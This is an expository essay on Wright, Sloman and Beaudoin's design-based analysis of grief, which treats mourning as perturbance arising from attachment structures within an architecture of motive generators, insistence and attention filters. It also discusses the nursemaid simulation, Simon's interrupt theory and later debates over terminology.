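# Wright, Sloman and Beaudoin's design-based analysis of grief

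## The design-based approach and the architecture of motives

The design-based analysis of grief is an attempt to explain mourning by working out what kind of information-processing system could mourn. Ian Wright, Aaron Sloman and Luc Beaudoin set it out in *Towards a Design-Based Analysis of Emotional Episodes*, a 1996 article in *Philosophy, Psychiatry, and Psychology*. All three belonged to the Cognition and Affect project at the University of Birmingham, which began in 1991 and drew on computer science and psychology. Wright and Beaudoin were research students there, and the article relies heavily on Beaudoin's doctoral work, as Beaudoin recalls in *Why You Can't Stop Thinking About Them*, a 2026 newsletter post.

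A bereaved person cannot stop thinking about the dead. Memories and wishes that concern the lost person interrupt work and conversation, and a decision to think about something else doesn't hold for long. Wright, Sloman and Beaudoin call such a partial or total loss of control of attention perturbance. In grief, they trace it to an attachment structure, the motives, expectations and habits that a relationship builds up across a mind. Because people can only lose control of something they normally control, the explanation has to begin with how a mind directs its attention.

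The article may soon find new readers, thirty years on, as Beaudoin reports that it has been selected for a four-volume reference work of 2026, *Artificial Intelligence: Critical Concepts in Cognitive Science*. Ronald Chrisley (2000) had already compiled a four-volume collection of primary texts and historical accounts under the same title. Routledge's page for the series *Critical Concepts in Cognitive Science* lists only Chrisley's set, as a first edition of January 2001. The 2026 set could therefore be a new edition or a reissue, but the listing doesn't show which.

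### Explaining a mind by designing one

Wright and his co-authors looked for mechanisms that could produce mental phenomena, whether in people, other animals or robots. Beaudoin, Pudło and Hyniewska (2020) describe the procedure most fully in *Mental Perturbance*, a later update of the article. The researcher first studies the system's environment and works out the requirements, meaning what the system must be able to do there. The researcher then proposes candidate designs, ideally several, since more than one might meet the requirements. The next step is to turn a design into a working program and run it in a simulated or real environment. The researcher then checks the program against the design, and the design against the requirements. Usually something doesn't match, and the researcher repeats the whole procedure.

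Beaudoin and colleagues want to explain how a mind can have an intrusive thought at all before studying what such thoughts correlate with. A psychologist could measure how often mourners report intrusive thoughts and whether the number rises with closeness to the dead person. The results would be worth knowing and might support good predictions, but they wouldn't explain how intrusive thoughts are possible. Beaudoin and colleagues propose testing any theory of emotion by asking whether someone could use it as a design for a working system that explains behaviour. If not, they consider the theory incomplete or wrong.

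The Birmingham group began by describing an architecture, meaning the arrangement of a mind's information-processing parts and the ways they act on one another, and then named the states that such an architecture can get into. This let them proceed without first settling what "emotion" means. Psychologists have never agreed on a definition, and a 2010 survey of 34 emotion researchers by the psychologist Carroll Izard found a wide variety. The approach still calls for careful thought about concepts. Beaudoin and colleagues argue that researchers should analyse what people mean by words such as "goal" before running statistics on how people use them, and complain that psychology programmes rarely teach this skill.

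### A nursery full of robots

The relevant requirements are those of an autonomous agent. Such an agent has many motives of its own, with no single master goal behind them. It lives in a world that changes quickly, that may be hostile to what it wants, and that it cannot fully predict or control, and it has limited time and capacity for thought.

These features seem uncontroversial. *A Proposal for a Study of Motive Processing* (Beaudoin and Sloman, 1991) describes them as easy to understand but hard to keep in mind while designing. A person can't be in two places at once, or assess and plan for a large set of motives at once. Events sometimes move too fast for anyone to think through the options. People must be interruptible to survive, but they could not function if everything interrupted them.

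Beaudoin and Sloman proposed a toy world, which Sloman had first described in 1986, to make these demands concrete. An intelligent machine called the "nursemaid", which cannot move, looks after robot babies in a nursery with ditches around its edge. It sees and acts through robot nannies. The babies wander and can fall into a ditch, run out of battery or catch an illness. When too many of them crowd into one area, some turn into "thugs" who hit the others. The infirmary can handle about three patients at a time, and only if a nanny is present. The nannies are simple machines. They can see through fences but not walls, they cannot talk to one another, and most can carry only one baby at a time. When a nanny detects a problem, it sends the nursemaid a signal whose intensity it calculates by a simple rule. For instance, the signal is more intense the nearer a baby is to the ditch.

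Beaudoin and Sloman describe a scenario in which several problems arise in this nursery at once. One area holds more than three babies, the level above which they may become violent, and a nanny reports that a baby's battery is low. The nursemaid deals with the crowding first and tells a nanny to carry one baby next door. It has just turned to the battery when its monitoring, which runs alongside its planning, detects that one of the older babies is missing. Because the nursemaid gives priority to older babies, this signal is intense enough to interrupt it. It asks every nanny for a view of its area, plans to start a search if the baby is still missing a little later, and goes back to the low battery. The recharge point is in another area, so the nursemaid also has to move a baby out of there to avoid overcrowding. Then it sends a nanny to look in the one section it hasn't been watching.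 Meanwhile, another baby's battery is running down, and the nursemaid pays no attention to it.

That last neglected battery is perhaps the most useful detail in the story. The nursemaid overlooked the problem rather than judging it unimportant, and because its capacity for thought is limited, it will always overlook something.

### From requirements to architecture

What parts would an agent need to cope with this? One can get surprisingly far by taking the requirements one at a time.

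An agent that checked its surroundings only after it had finished thinking would be too late to save the baby at the edge of the ditch. It therefore needs motive generators, which detect dangers and opportunities while it is thinking and turn them into motives. They work fast, and many can run in parallel, in what Beaudoin and colleagues call the reactive layer of the mind. The agent's motivators underlie these generators. They are internal states, such as a desire, a fear or a standing attachment, that evaluate something and tend to produce or influence goals. In the nursery, the disposition to care for each baby is a separate motivator, and even one baby can give rise to conflicting goals.

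Many generators working in parallel will produce more motives than the agent can think about, so something must choose among them. Evaluating each new motive carefully would use up the limited capacity for thought that the choice is meant to protect. The choice must therefore take little thought, which means it has to be crude.

A motive's insistence is its power to get through to deliberate thought. When a motive appears, a quick mechanism sets its insistence by using rules of thumb to estimate the motive's importance and urgency. An attention filter then stops motives whose insistence is too low. The filter's threshold rises when the agent is busy with something important and urgent, and falls when the agent has little to do. The filter will let some trivial motives through and stop some serious ones. Beaudoin and colleagues regard a perfect filter as impossible. A filter that never made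 mistakes would have to know and consider so much that it would itself need protection from interruption.

A motive that gets through reaches the management processes, which have limited capacity. They assess goals, plan, schedule and decide, which people ordinarily call thinking about a problem. The nursemaid is supposed to be able to produce a partial plan when time is short, or to suspend a plan and resume it later, provided the world hasn't changed so much that the plan no longer makes sense.

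Thinking can also waste resources. An agent might plan one goal for too long, or work out how long a plan will take when it should be planning. So the agent has to decide what to think about and in which order, which Beaudoin and Sloman call "deliberation scheduling". The developed architecture adds another layer, meta-management, which monitors the management processes and tries to control them. It might postpone all thought of a new goal until the evening, but this can fail because the decision doesn't stop the motive generators.

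Beaudoin and colleagues follow a single motive through these parts. An agent finds a chance to take in energy. A generator in the reactive layer produces a motive to approach the source, and a quick estimate sets the motive's insistence, which is presumably high because the agent is hungry and such chances are rare. If there is no threat, the motive passes the filter, and management can consider whether the food is worth the trip. If the agent is under attack, the filter threshold rises above the motive's insistence and the motive is blocked. The agent hasn't weighed food against safety, and its management processes may never register that there was any food. If the attack ends and the chance is still there, a renewed motive could get through with the same insistence as before, because the threshold has dropped.

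### Four ways for a motive to matter

In everyday speech a "strong" motive can be strong in several senses, and the theory depends on keeping them apart.

Importance is how much a goal matters to the agent. Some goals matter for their own sake and others because they lead to something else, so a goal can serve a vital end and still have little importance if there are other ways to reach that end. Urgency is about time. At a quarter to five, someone has fifteen minutes left to catch the five o'clock train, while a late essay loses five points a day. Intensity, in the later papers, is a motive's power to drive behaviour, but the 1991 proposal uses "intensity" for the strength of a nanny's signal, which is the basis of insistence. Insistence is only the power to get past the filter and interrupt or influence deliberate thought.

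Insistence is supposed to track importance and urgency, and it mostly has to if the agent is to survive. But it is a quick, rough estimate and can be far off. Beaudoin and colleagues give the earworm as the extreme case, since a tune that keeps coming back could have no importance, urgency or intensity and still be very insistent. An important and urgent motive can also have too little insistence, as when someone remembers a tax deadline the day after.

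Not all of this can be reduced to numbers on a common scale. Beaudoin and Sloman point out that a person who wants to stay healthy and to keep up good relations with friends may have no single measure for comparing goals that serve one with goals that serve the other. Insistence need not be an explicit number either. A parent may have learned to see certain situations as dangerous to a child, and that perception captures attention without any mechanism looking up a value and comparing it with a threshold.

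The argument from requirements shows that a mind with these parts could meet the demands, and it suggests that fast, fallible selection is hard to avoid for any agent that has more motives than it can think about. It doesn't show that human beings have an attention filter, or that evolution produced this division into layers. Wright and colleagues expressly did not claim that their architecture is "part of the causal structure of the human mind", and presented it as an early stage in a search for a deeper and more general one. *Computational Modelling Of Motive-Management Processes* (Sloman, Beaudoin and Wright, 1994) explains the project's phrase for its designs, "broad and shallow", as meaning that they combine many capacities but implement most of them in little depth. *MINDER1* (Wright and Sloman, 1997) describes a later program, an agent that realises part of the architecture in a simulated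 world. The program is evidence that some of the parts can work together, but it can't establish whether a grieving person works the same way.

### What the group took from Herbert Simon

Much of the reasoning goes back to Herbert Simon, the economist and pioneer of artificial intelligence, as the Birmingham group openly acknowledged. In 1967 Simon published what psychologists now call the interrupt theory of emotion. Like the group, he began with what an agent needs if it has several motives and limited means. He assumed a central processor that mostly handles one thing at a time. Such a processor must be able to break off when a more pressing need comes up, and Simon identified emotions with these interrupts.

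Sloman and Monica Croucher developed the idea in 1981, in work that Beaudoin, in *More about the significance of mental perturbance*, treats as the true origin of the theory. The group kept Simon's starting point and changed a good deal of the rest. Its members specified an architecture, which Simon had not done explicitly, and they allowed more to go on at once, so that an agent can reflect on its thinking while it thinks. They also had a wider range of minds in view, where Simon's subject was human information processing. (This comparison comes mostly from Beaudoin, who is hardly a neutral party, but the differences are specific enough to check against Simon's text.)

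For grief, two of the changes matter most. One is that a motive can affect thought without interrupting it. It may use up capacity that another problem needs, or make thinking slower or more careful, while the agent carries on with its task. The other is the notion of insistence, which Simon's theory lacked. Unlike an interrupt, which is an event, insistence is a disposition, so it can be present when nothing is happening. A widower who works for an hour without thinking of his wife has had no interrupt in that hour, but the motives that concern her may be as insistent as ever, held back only while the work keeps the filter high.

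## Perturbance: when motives hold attention against the agent's will

Wright and colleagues described perturbance in 1996 as a partial or total loss of control of attention, which sounds like an event. But a widower who works for an hour without thinking of his wife is a problem for any definition based only on what is happening in his mind at the time. Beaudoin and colleagues later gave a more exact definition. An agent is in perturbance when some of its motivators tend to disrupt or otherwise affect its executive processes (their name for management and meta-management together), and would still tend to do so if the agent tried to stop them.

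The word "tend" means that the motivator need not be disrupting anything now. The agent need not be resisting it either. Someone who spends a happy afternoon daydreaming about a new lover hasn't tried to stop, but she is in perturbance if trying would fail. Beaudoin's thesis and later work by Wright list "manifest perturbance" as one pattern of thinking among several, which implies that a perturbance can also be latent.

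Only an agent that has some control of its attention can lose that control. Sloman (2001), in *Beyond Shallow Models of Emotion*, concludes that perturbance requires something like meta-management, which newborn babies and people with degenerative brain disease may lack. A newborn without meta-management isn't in perturbance, however often something interrupts it. Beaudoin and colleagues describe perturbance as reduced control over attention with respect to a particular cluster of motives, so a mourner might still control their attention well on every other subject.

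This distinguishes perturbance from what the psychologist Edward Watkins calls "repetitive thought", a category that includes planning and problem solving as well as worry and rumination. Watkins wanted a category that didn't depend on any theory. Beaudoin and colleagues think this is a mistake, because a theory has to name the mechanisms in the mind that produce the thoughts and let them through. The two concepts also apply to different people. A chess player who thinks about tomorrow's game all day, but could stop if she chose, has repetitive thoughts without perturbance. The widower at his desk is still in a state of perturbance during the hour when he has no repetitive thoughts.

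### Interruptions, moods, tunes and infatuations

In his *Commentary on "Towards a Design-Based Analysis of Emotional Episodes"*, the philosopher Dan Lloyd recalls puzzling over his response at home while his one-year-old daughter practised opening and closing a cabinet door. He thought how terrible it would be to lose a loved one, felt a pang of love for her, and stopped thinking about the paper. Lloyd calls these feelings perturbances. Whether they fit the later definition depends on whether he could have gone back to the paper if he had decided to. If he could have, this was an ordinary interruption, like the nursemaid's discovery that a baby is missing.

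A useful interruption can still count as perturbance. A parent who sees a toddler at the edge of a pond can't put off thinking about it, and on a literal reading that is perturbance, although nobody would want the parent to have better control of their attention. Beaudoin and colleagues call the concept "afunctional", meaning that it doesn't depend on whether the state serves any purpose. This seems consistent, but it means that perturbance can occur without anything having gone wrong.

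Moods don't qualify. Beaudoin and colleagues exclude them because perturbance involves some particular content that keeps tending to come to mind. A man in an irritable mood may snap at everyone without any one matter holding his attention. (If he is irritable because he can't stop going over an insult, he has a mood and a perturbance.)

However, the same paper also extends the concept to some alarms, which are fast signals that affect the whole mind at once, such as the jolt when someone suddenly realises that a plan would end in disaster. Beaudoin and colleagues allow that such signals can disturb deliberate thought without carrying any content. If a disturbance with no content can count as perturbance, lack of content can't rule out a mood. Duration can't rule one out either, because perturbances can last for months. The definition would be tidier without the extension to alarms.

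An earworm qualifies as perturbance if the listener can't keep the tune away. Beaudoin and colleagues use it to argue that there is no sharp line between cognition and emotion. But the example doesn't fit the definition easily, because a motivator is supposed to evaluate something and to produce or influence goals, and it's hard to see what an earworm evaluates. Either "motivator" has to cover almost anything insistent, or the earworm only resembles perturbance.

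Infatuation is the clearest case. The psychologist Dorothy Tennov named it "limerence" in 1979, and researchers on romantic love seem to agree that intrusive thinking about the loved person partly defines it. One diary she collected contains the line "Every thought winds back to you no matter how hard I try". The writer has tried and failed to direct her thoughts elsewhere, so we don't have to guess whether she could. Many infatuated people know that they have lost control of their attention, but the definition of perturbance doesn't require them to know it. Sloman notes that some people think it obvious that a person can be infatuated without realising it, even when friends have noticed.

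Sloman describes settled love, such as a parent's love for a grown child, as an attitude, a set of dispositions that are dormant most of the time but can produce emotional episodes when triggered. That sounds a good deal like latent perturbance. The difference must lie in how readily the motives would capture attention and how hard they would be to dislodge, but no version of the definition sets a threshold for either. Perhaps none could, if loss of control comes in degrees.

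### Why a sound design would still get stuck

According to the Birmingham group, any mind that meets the requirements of autonomous agency will be liable to problems such as being unable to stop thinking about an unsuitable lover, even though nobody would deliberately design it that way.

The original argument comes from Sloman and Croucher's *Why robots will have emotions* (1981). They held that when a motive is fulfilled or violated, in reality or in imagination, the effects can disturb processes that other motives started. They called the resulting states emotions and predicted that robots would have them even if no programmer put them in.

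Wright, Sloman and Beaudoin start from the agent's limited capacity, which makes an attention filter necessary. The agent has to estimate insistence without deliberating, so it relies on rules of thumb, which are sometimes wrong.

The argument also requires the errors in the estimates to be systematic. A rule that overrates a motive will do so whenever the same conditions recur, so the same motive gets through repeatedly. If the errors were random, a trivial motive that got through once would probably not do so again.

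The agent could still cope with this if it could correct the estimate, so the argument also depends on the premise that reflective control is only partial. Beaudoin and colleagues give the example of an agent who is attracted to someone but whose own norms rule out pursuing them. The agent considers the motive and rejects it in deliberate thought, but the attraction comes from fast mechanisms that keep producing the motive and giving it high insistence. Some motives will therefore return after the agent has rejected them, and an agent with a motive that tends to do this is in perturbance.

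The premise about partial control is the most open to doubt. A designer could seemingly give meta-management a switch that sets insistence to zero for any motive the agent has considered and rejected, perhaps with one line of code. Sloman's architecture has no such switch, and he stipulates that none of its layers is in total control, but that doesn't show that every workable design must have this limit.

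A switch that let an agent silence any motive at will would be dangerous, because the agent could silence its hunger, or its fear of a threat that it had wrongly dismissed. A safe design would let some motives come back however firmly the agent had rejected them. Since the agent can't always tell which rejections are mistakes, some of those motives will be ones it would be better off without. This gives a reason to accept partial control besides the fact that people can't always stop thinking about something, which is what the argument is meant to explain. It makes partial control plausible for any agent that can misjudge its own needs, but doesn't prove it, because a designer might allow the switch for some motives and not for others.

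Memory provides some independent support. Beaudoin and colleagues point out that people can't make themselves remember a phone number just by deciding to. They have to do it indirectly, for instance by recalling the number several times. If deliberate thought can't directly control memory, it would be unsurprising if it couldn't directly control the mechanisms that set insistence either.

Limited capacity is a safer premise, at least for people. But Sloman accepts that the crude mechanisms wouldn't need to override the intelligent ones if the intelligent ones were faster and had more complete information. So the argument gets weaker the faster an agent thinks relative to the world it lives in.

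### The comparison with thrashing

Sloman and Croucher compared these states to thrashing in a computer's operating system. When a computer runs more programs than its memory can hold, the operating system moves data between the memory and the disk. If the load gets too heavy, the machine spends most of its time moving data and hardly any running the programs. This happens because parts that each do a sensible job have too little memory for the load. Engineers don't design an operating system to thrash, and they can't stop it by removing a thrashing component, because there isn't one.

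Perturbance is supposed to arise in the same way. Evolution or a designer has to provide motive generators, a way of setting insistence, a filter and management processes, but not perturbance itself. So it would be a mistake to look for the purpose of an intrusive thought the way one looks for the purpose of the heart.

Perturbance differs from thrashing in that it often gets worse when there is less to do. Thrashing comes from overload, and a user can usually stop it by closing some programs. Beaudoin and colleagues observe that insistent motivators can become especially prominent in bed, where nothing else competes for attention and tiredness makes it harder to postpone a thought. In Beaudoin's theory of sleep onset, perturbance is one of the things that delay sleep. He used this theory to derive a technique in which the sleepless person imagines a series of unrelated scenes, partly to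 keep insistent motives from taking over. This is a rare case of the theory leading to something that could be tested on people, and Beaudoin and colleagues leave open whether thorough experiments will support the technique.

A side effect can later become useful. Beaudoin and colleagues suggest that visible infatuation may help to win a mate, because it is hard to fake and shows that the infatuated person is using scarce attention on them. If so, natural selection could have favoured perturbance, or at least signs of it, after it first appeared as a by-product. This is compatible with the argument about its origin, but it means that "side effect" doesn't fully describe human infatuation.

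### What the robots would and wouldn't have

In *What Are Emotion Theories About?* (2004), Sloman complains that many readers took the title of the 1981 paper to mean that intelligence requires emotions. He and Croucher had argued that an intelligent robot with limited resources in a fast-changing world would need mechanisms that inevitably make emotional states possible. It doesn't follow that the robot needs the states. Sloman finds the same error in the neurologist Antonio Damasio's argument from patients with frontal lobe damage, who lose both some emotional capacities and some of their good sense. Both abilities might depend on a shared mechanism without either depending on the other.

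In *Emotions*, a posting to an internet newsgroup on artificial intelligence, Sloman (1990) argues that feeling an emotion requires additional self-monitoring mechanisms. To have the full human range of feelings, including nausea and being startled, a robot would need a body like ours or a simulation of its feedback. But he thinks a more or less disembodied intelligence with the right architecture could look forward with excitement to a deep mathematical discovery and be sorrowful when it failed to come.

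Wright and Sloman partly tested the side-effect argument with MINDER1, their partial version of the architecture in a simulated world. Their main result was that perturbance could emerge from interactions between parts of the program.

Perturbance emerges in MINDER1 as a state of the system's processing as a whole, unlike emotions in the programs that Sloman calls shallow. A typical shallow program has a component labelled "emotion", which checks for certain conditions and then sets a variable named "angry" or "frightened". Because the programmer put the emotions in by hand, we can't use such a program to learn whether emotions arise from the requirements of agency. Sloman made one himself, with simulated robots that can be glum, surprised, neutral or happy, and he regards it as only an elementary teaching tool.

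Sloman argues that a single example is enough to establish that something can happen, though it may be hard to check that the example fits the description. So if perturbance occurred even once in MINDER1, an architecture of this kind can get into perturbance, and the 1981 argument is right about what is possible. Counting interruptions is not enough to establish that it occurred, because the definition requires that the motives would have kept holding attention despite an attempt to postpone them. A researcher can check this directly in a program by restoring the same state and adding the attempt, which a psychologist cannot do with a mourner.

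MINDER1 did not simulate grief. To do so, a program would have to form an attachment over the course of a relationship and then react to a death. In 2020, Beaudoin and colleagues still listed detailed models of grieving among the work researchers could develop. MINDER1 supports the claim that perturbance can arise without being designed, but the application to mourning rests on other grounds.

### "Perturbance" or "tertiary emotion"

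Sloman and Croucher had called these states emotions. Beaudoin coined "perturbance" in 1992 because he saw too much confusion and debate over what "emotion" means, and he wanted researchers to discuss the state itself. The 1996 article used his term. Beaudoin then left the field for a time, and Sloman began using "tertiary emotions" instead.

Sloman wanted to set perturbance beside the primary and secondary emotions that Damasio and others had described, and to tie each kind to a layer of the architecture. Primary emotions, such as being startled or frozen with terror, need only the reactive layer. Secondary emotions, such as apprehension and relief, need a deliberative layer that can work out what might happen or might have happened. Tertiary emotions, such as infatuation and humiliation, need meta-management, since they involve losing control of thought. Sloman thought that theorists of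 emotion disagree so much partly because they have studied different layers and taken them for the whole. He admitted that the scheme was somewhat superficial, since it doesn't distinguish a flash of anger from months of brooding.

Beaudoin writes that he understands these reasons but strongly disagrees with the change. His main objection is that grief and infatuation can last for months, whereas emotion researchers, he reports, now agree that emotions are short-lived. Anyone who calls grief a tertiary emotion therefore has to argue about whether it is an emotion at all before discussing how it affects attention. With Pudło and Hyniewska, he also rejects the term "primary emotions" and prefers "alarms".

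The point about duration would not have troubled Sloman much. In 2004 he cited the 1996 article as an attempt to show how a long-term emotion such as grief could exist as a disposition that rarely shows itself, and he blamed "terminological disarray" for definitions that exclude such states. But in the same work he also wrote that the everyday concept of emotion is too flawed to be useful in scientific theories, and Beaudoin avoids the word for nearly the same reason. Sloman's label has the advantage of indicating where in the architecture the state arises. Beaudoin's fits the definition better, because the definition doesn't mention emotion and an earworm can meet it without being an emotion.

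## Grief as an attachment structure reacting to a death

Wright and colleagues took the evidence for their account of grief from short first-person reports of bereavement, which they quoted and used to work out what a theory of grief has to explain. Lloyd thought this was promising and unusual, since psychologists who explain the mind by the functions of its parts normally start from responses observed in experiments.

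Other commentators, Cristiano Castelfranchi and Maria Miceli (1996), identified four features of grief in the reports: intrusive thoughts about the loss, rejection of certain beliefs because they are painful, descriptions of ways of coping, and mourners' wishes about their own emotional state, such as to keep it under control. Castelfranchi and Miceli considered psychological models of these features usually less specific and less explanatory than Wright, Sloman and Beaudoin's.

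In a third commentary, which Beaudoin reproduces, the philosopher Margaret Boden noted that the mourners often describe grief in terms of control and disposition, rather than only how it feels. This makes their reports more useful to the theory. A mourner who says that she can't keep her mind on anything is reporting a loss of control, which we couldn't infer from "I feel hollow."

One sincere report is strong evidence that there is something to explain. But we can't tell from a handful of reports how common a feature is, and people who put their grief into words may not be typical. A mourner also can't observe the mechanism itself. She can notice that a thought came back, but not that a filter let it through, and she can't report the motives that the filter stopped. If the reports shaped the account, its fit with them is not a test of it, and a test would need reports from other mourners.

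### What a relationship builds

An attachment structure is what a mind accumulates about one person during a relationship. Beaudoin and colleagues say it includes motives, the generators that produce them, the rules that set their insistence, other fast reactions, and plans. A man married for thirty years, for example, buys the bread his wife likes, listens for her key at six, saves up stories to tell her, and keeps Thursdays free because she swims then. He never chose most of these dispositions, and he may never have put some of them into words.

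Beaudoin's multi-part essay *What is Grief and What Causes It to Endure?* (2026) calls attachment structures "highly distributed". In his account, love involves every layer of the mind. The reactive layer responds to signs of the other person with alarm or comfort. The deliberative layer holds a working picture of them and makes plans that include them. The reflective layer, which includes meta-management, can assess the commitments themselves.

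The insistence of these motives normally rises and falls. If the wife is two hours late, her husband can think of little else, but when she rings from the station, his worry subsides and he goes back to his book. Beaudoin describes this as a system for regulating security, in which threat or uncertainty makes the relevant motives insistent and reassurance makes them less so. When regulation fails, insistence can stay high. Death is the extreme case, because reassurance can never come.

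The husband can come to believe in a moment that his wife is dead, but this belief doesn't change his dispositions, so they stay active. Beaudoin compares the mourner to someone who moves to a country where people drive on the other side of the road. The driver learns the new rule at once but still looks the wrong way at junctions, because looking depends on habits of perception and attention that learning the rule doesn't change.

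There is also a design reason for this. A motive generator that checked every relevant belief before it produced a motive would be too slow to be much use in an emergency. Insistence has to be a rough estimate for the same reason. A mind also has no obvious way to find everything that needs changing. Beaudoin and colleagues argue that some motives have no explicit representation, even an unconscious one, and exist only in the way the architecture works. If part of an attachment is like that, the mourner has no stored item to delete.

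### The definition and the four features

Wright and colleagues define grief as "an extended process of cognitive reorganization" characterised by "negatively valenced perturbant states", states of perturbance in which the mourner evaluates something as bad. The attachment structure's reaction to news of the death causes these states. Beaudoin and colleagues, restating the claim in 2020, add that grief is "(often)" like this, which leaves room for other kinds of grief.

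The word "news" in the definition matters because a woman whose son has drowned at sea doesn't grieve until she hears of it, and she would grieve just as much over a false report. But the definition fits badly where no one has died, as when a husband grieves for a wife with advanced dementia. Beaudoin has since widened it to cover news of the loss of someone or something.

This account explains intrusive thoughts better than it explains any other feature of grief. Beaudoin and colleagues suggest that grief consumes the mourner because the attachment structure overloads the limited capacity of deliberate thought with highly insistent motives. This is more than a restatement, because the Birmingham group's reasons for limited capacity and crude estimates of insistence came from thinking about robot babies and ditches, not grief. Calling a motive "insistent" would still explain nothing if the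 only sign of insistence were that the motive intrudes. The account avoids this problem to the extent that it traces insistence to rules built up by the relationship. If that is right, a daughter who looked after her mother every day should have more intrusive thoughts than a sister who loved their mother equally but lived abroad, and this could be tested.

The rejection of painful beliefs covers two things that are easy to confuse. A widow who listens for her husband's car at six still has an expectation that his death has made false, as one would predict of an attachment structure, but she isn't refusing to believe anything. A father who won't accept what the doctor tells him is rejecting a belief, and here the theory mostly puts a familiar observation into new words. One can say that the belief hurts, that the hurt produces a motive to end it, and that he ends it by turning away from the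 belief. But the architecture's filter and insistence rules govern which motives get attention and don't determine which beliefs a person accepts.

It does better with coping. Someone who keeps busy after a funeral is keeping the filter's threshold high. Someone who gives away the clothes is removing things that set off the generators. Both work on the mechanism indirectly, and this would explain why they can help when simply deciding not to think about it fails. What the theory can't tell us is who will choose which. Beaudoin's example is the play *Rabbit Hole*, in which a couple lose their small son, and one parent wants to move house while the other wants to stay. He reads the first as trying to reduce the reminders and the second as trying to preserve some continuity with the life they had. Their disagreement can itself become something neither can stop thinking about. (This is a reading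 of fiction, so it shows how the idea applies and isn't evidence for it.)

Mourners also have wishes and feelings about their grieving. A man may want to get through a meeting without crying, or be ashamed that he enjoyed a party. The architecture explains how this is possible, because it includes meta-management, which lets an agent monitor its own thinking. It can't explain why a mourner feels that he *ought* to go on grieving, because that depends on his standards and those of the people around him.

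### A wish that comes back

Some invented numbers can show how the parts work together. Suppose that insistence runs from 0 to 10, and that the filter's threshold is 2 when a woman called Ruth is idle, 5 when she is doing routine work and 9 when she is dealing with an emergency. Ruth's father died three weeks ago. For years she had phoned him whenever his football team won. (All of these values are illustrations, and nobody has measured anything of the kind.)

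Ruth is checking invoices when she sees a headline on her screen saying that the team has won. A generator produces the wish to phone her father, and a quick estimate gives the wish an insistence of 8. This is above the threshold of 5, so the wish gets through, and she picks up the phone before she remembers that he is dead. Her management processes consider the wish and reject it because there is nobody to ring. She decides not to think about him until the evening.

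But Ruth rejected the wish in deliberate thought, which didn't alter the generator or the rule that gave the wish its 8. A few minutes later she sees the headline again, and the wish comes back as strong as before. She concentrates harder, which might raise the threshold to 7, but the wish still gets through. Then a customer rings with an emergency. The threshold goes up to 9 until the call ends half an hour later, and in that time Ruth doesn't think of her father at all.

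Over the following months the attachment structure changes. Fewer things set off the wish, and the rule gives it less insistence when something does. News of a win may start to produce a wish to ring her brother instead. If we leave the thresholds as they were and change only the insistence, the pattern looks like this:

| Time since the death | Insistence of the wish | Idle (threshold 2) | Routine work (threshold 5) | Emergency (threshold 9) |
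|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three weeks | 8 | gets through | gets through | stays out |
| Six months | 4 | gets through | stays out | stays out |
| Two years | 1 | stays out | stays out | stays out |

A customer who speaks to Ruth only in emergencies would never see the wish distract her. A colleague at the next desk might think after six months that Ruth was over it, while she still lay awake at night wanting to ring him. If the model is right, intrusive thoughts should disappear first from demanding situations and last from idle ones. Researchers could look for this pattern in mourners' diaries.

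Real grief would be less smooth. An anniversary might set off many generators at once and raise the wish's insistence back to 7. Anyone who chooses the numbers afterwards can fit them to almost any course of grief, so a serious test would need a measure of insistence other than a count of intrusions.

The theory explains the fall from 8 to 4 less well than the rest of the story. Beaudoin and colleagues propose that relearning and detachment require a great deal of rumination, which can also keep the perturbance going. Elsewhere in the paper, they give two reasons why it might. In their theory of sleep, deliberate thought about a motivator can maintain its insistence. In their account of memory, trying to recall something signals that it is worth keeping accessible, so an insistent motive strengthens the memories associated with it. Ruth may therefore be both dismantling and reinforcing her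 attachment to her father each time she thinks about him. The effect presumably depends on how she thinks about him, but the theory doesn't yet specify what makes the difference.

### Grief and limerence

Beaudoin and colleagues contrast grief with limerence, or infatuation. Limerence builds an attachment structure, with new motives and new rules of insistence, while grief dismantles one. The two overlap in heartbreak, when a rejected lover has to dismantle a structure that may be only a few months old while the other person is still alive. Limerence can also loosen an earlier attachment, which makes it easier to leave a partner or forget a former love.

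The 2020 paper doesn't settle what limerence and grief have in common that a long and happy marriage lacks. Such a marriage involves a large attachment structure but usually little perturbance. The perturbance in limerence and grief could come from changes in the structure, or from unsatisfied motives, since the new lover doesn't yet have the other person and the mourner no longer does. The example of a wife whose husband is working abroad for a year helps to separate these explanations. Her attachment needn't be changing much, but she may well find it hard to keep her mind off him. This suggests that unsatisfied motives can be enough to cause perturbance, and that the reorganisation of the attachment structure has more to do with how grief ends than with why it intrudes.

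Beaudoin and colleagues also argue that both states last too long to fit theories that treat every emotion as brief. A defender of such a theory could easily reply that grief is a long series of short emotions, such as a pang on Monday and a burst of anger on Wednesday, but would then have to explain what makes them all parts of one grief. Wright and colleagues hold that they belong together because they share a cause, a single attachment structure that persists even when the mourner feels nothing in particular.

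Philosophers have also concluded that grief is a process extended in time, as opposed to an episode or a state. Ratcliffe argues for this in *Grief and the Unity of Emotion*, starting from what grief is like for the person who has it. He points out that grief has many different ingredients, changes over time and has gaps. He finds its unity in what the mourner is recognising and responding to, whereas the Birmingham account finds it in a mechanism. The two answers seem compatible, and the agreement that grief is a process has some weight because Ratcliffe reached that conclusion without relying on an architecture.

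Appraisal theories explain each episode of an emotion by the person's evaluation of what is happening. Beaudoin and colleagues also object to this, because insistent thoughts often come without any new evaluation. Forty days after a death, for example, a mourner who has learned nothing new wants to talk to the dead person again because something activated a motive that was already there.

### Why it goes on for so long

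In the 2026 essay, Beaudoin asks why grief endures. Two of his reasons came up earlier in Ruth's case. The attachment structure is spread through the whole mind, so revising it is slow, and deliberate thought has little control over the mechanisms that make motives insistent.

The driving comparison makes the first reason plausible but also shows its limits, since most people who move abroad drive safely within weeks and grief often takes far longer. One difference may be that the driver can replace the old habit with a new one and practise it at every junction. The mourner is repeatedly reminded that the old habits no longer work, but often has nothing to replace them with.

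Beaudoin's third reason is the "if only" thought. A mind that can imagine how things might have gone differently can learn from its mistakes. After a child nearly falls down the stairs, a parent pictures the fall and fits a gate. After a death, the same process continues, with thoughts such as "if only I had made him see the doctor in March." It can produce guilt and a motive to put things right. Since nothing can, the motive remains unsatisfied and the process starts again.

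There is some evidence that mourners' imagination stays tied to the person who died. *Gone but Not Forgotten*, from the Association for Psychological Science, reports a study of people with complicated grief, in which yearning and waves of painful emotion don't subside as they do for most mourners. These people could have trouble recalling specific past events or imagining specific future ones, but not when the events involved the partner they had lost. This is roughly what one would expect if the attachment structure were still supplying the material for their plans. But severe grief could equally produce the imagining, so the study doesn't show that the imagining prolongs the grief.

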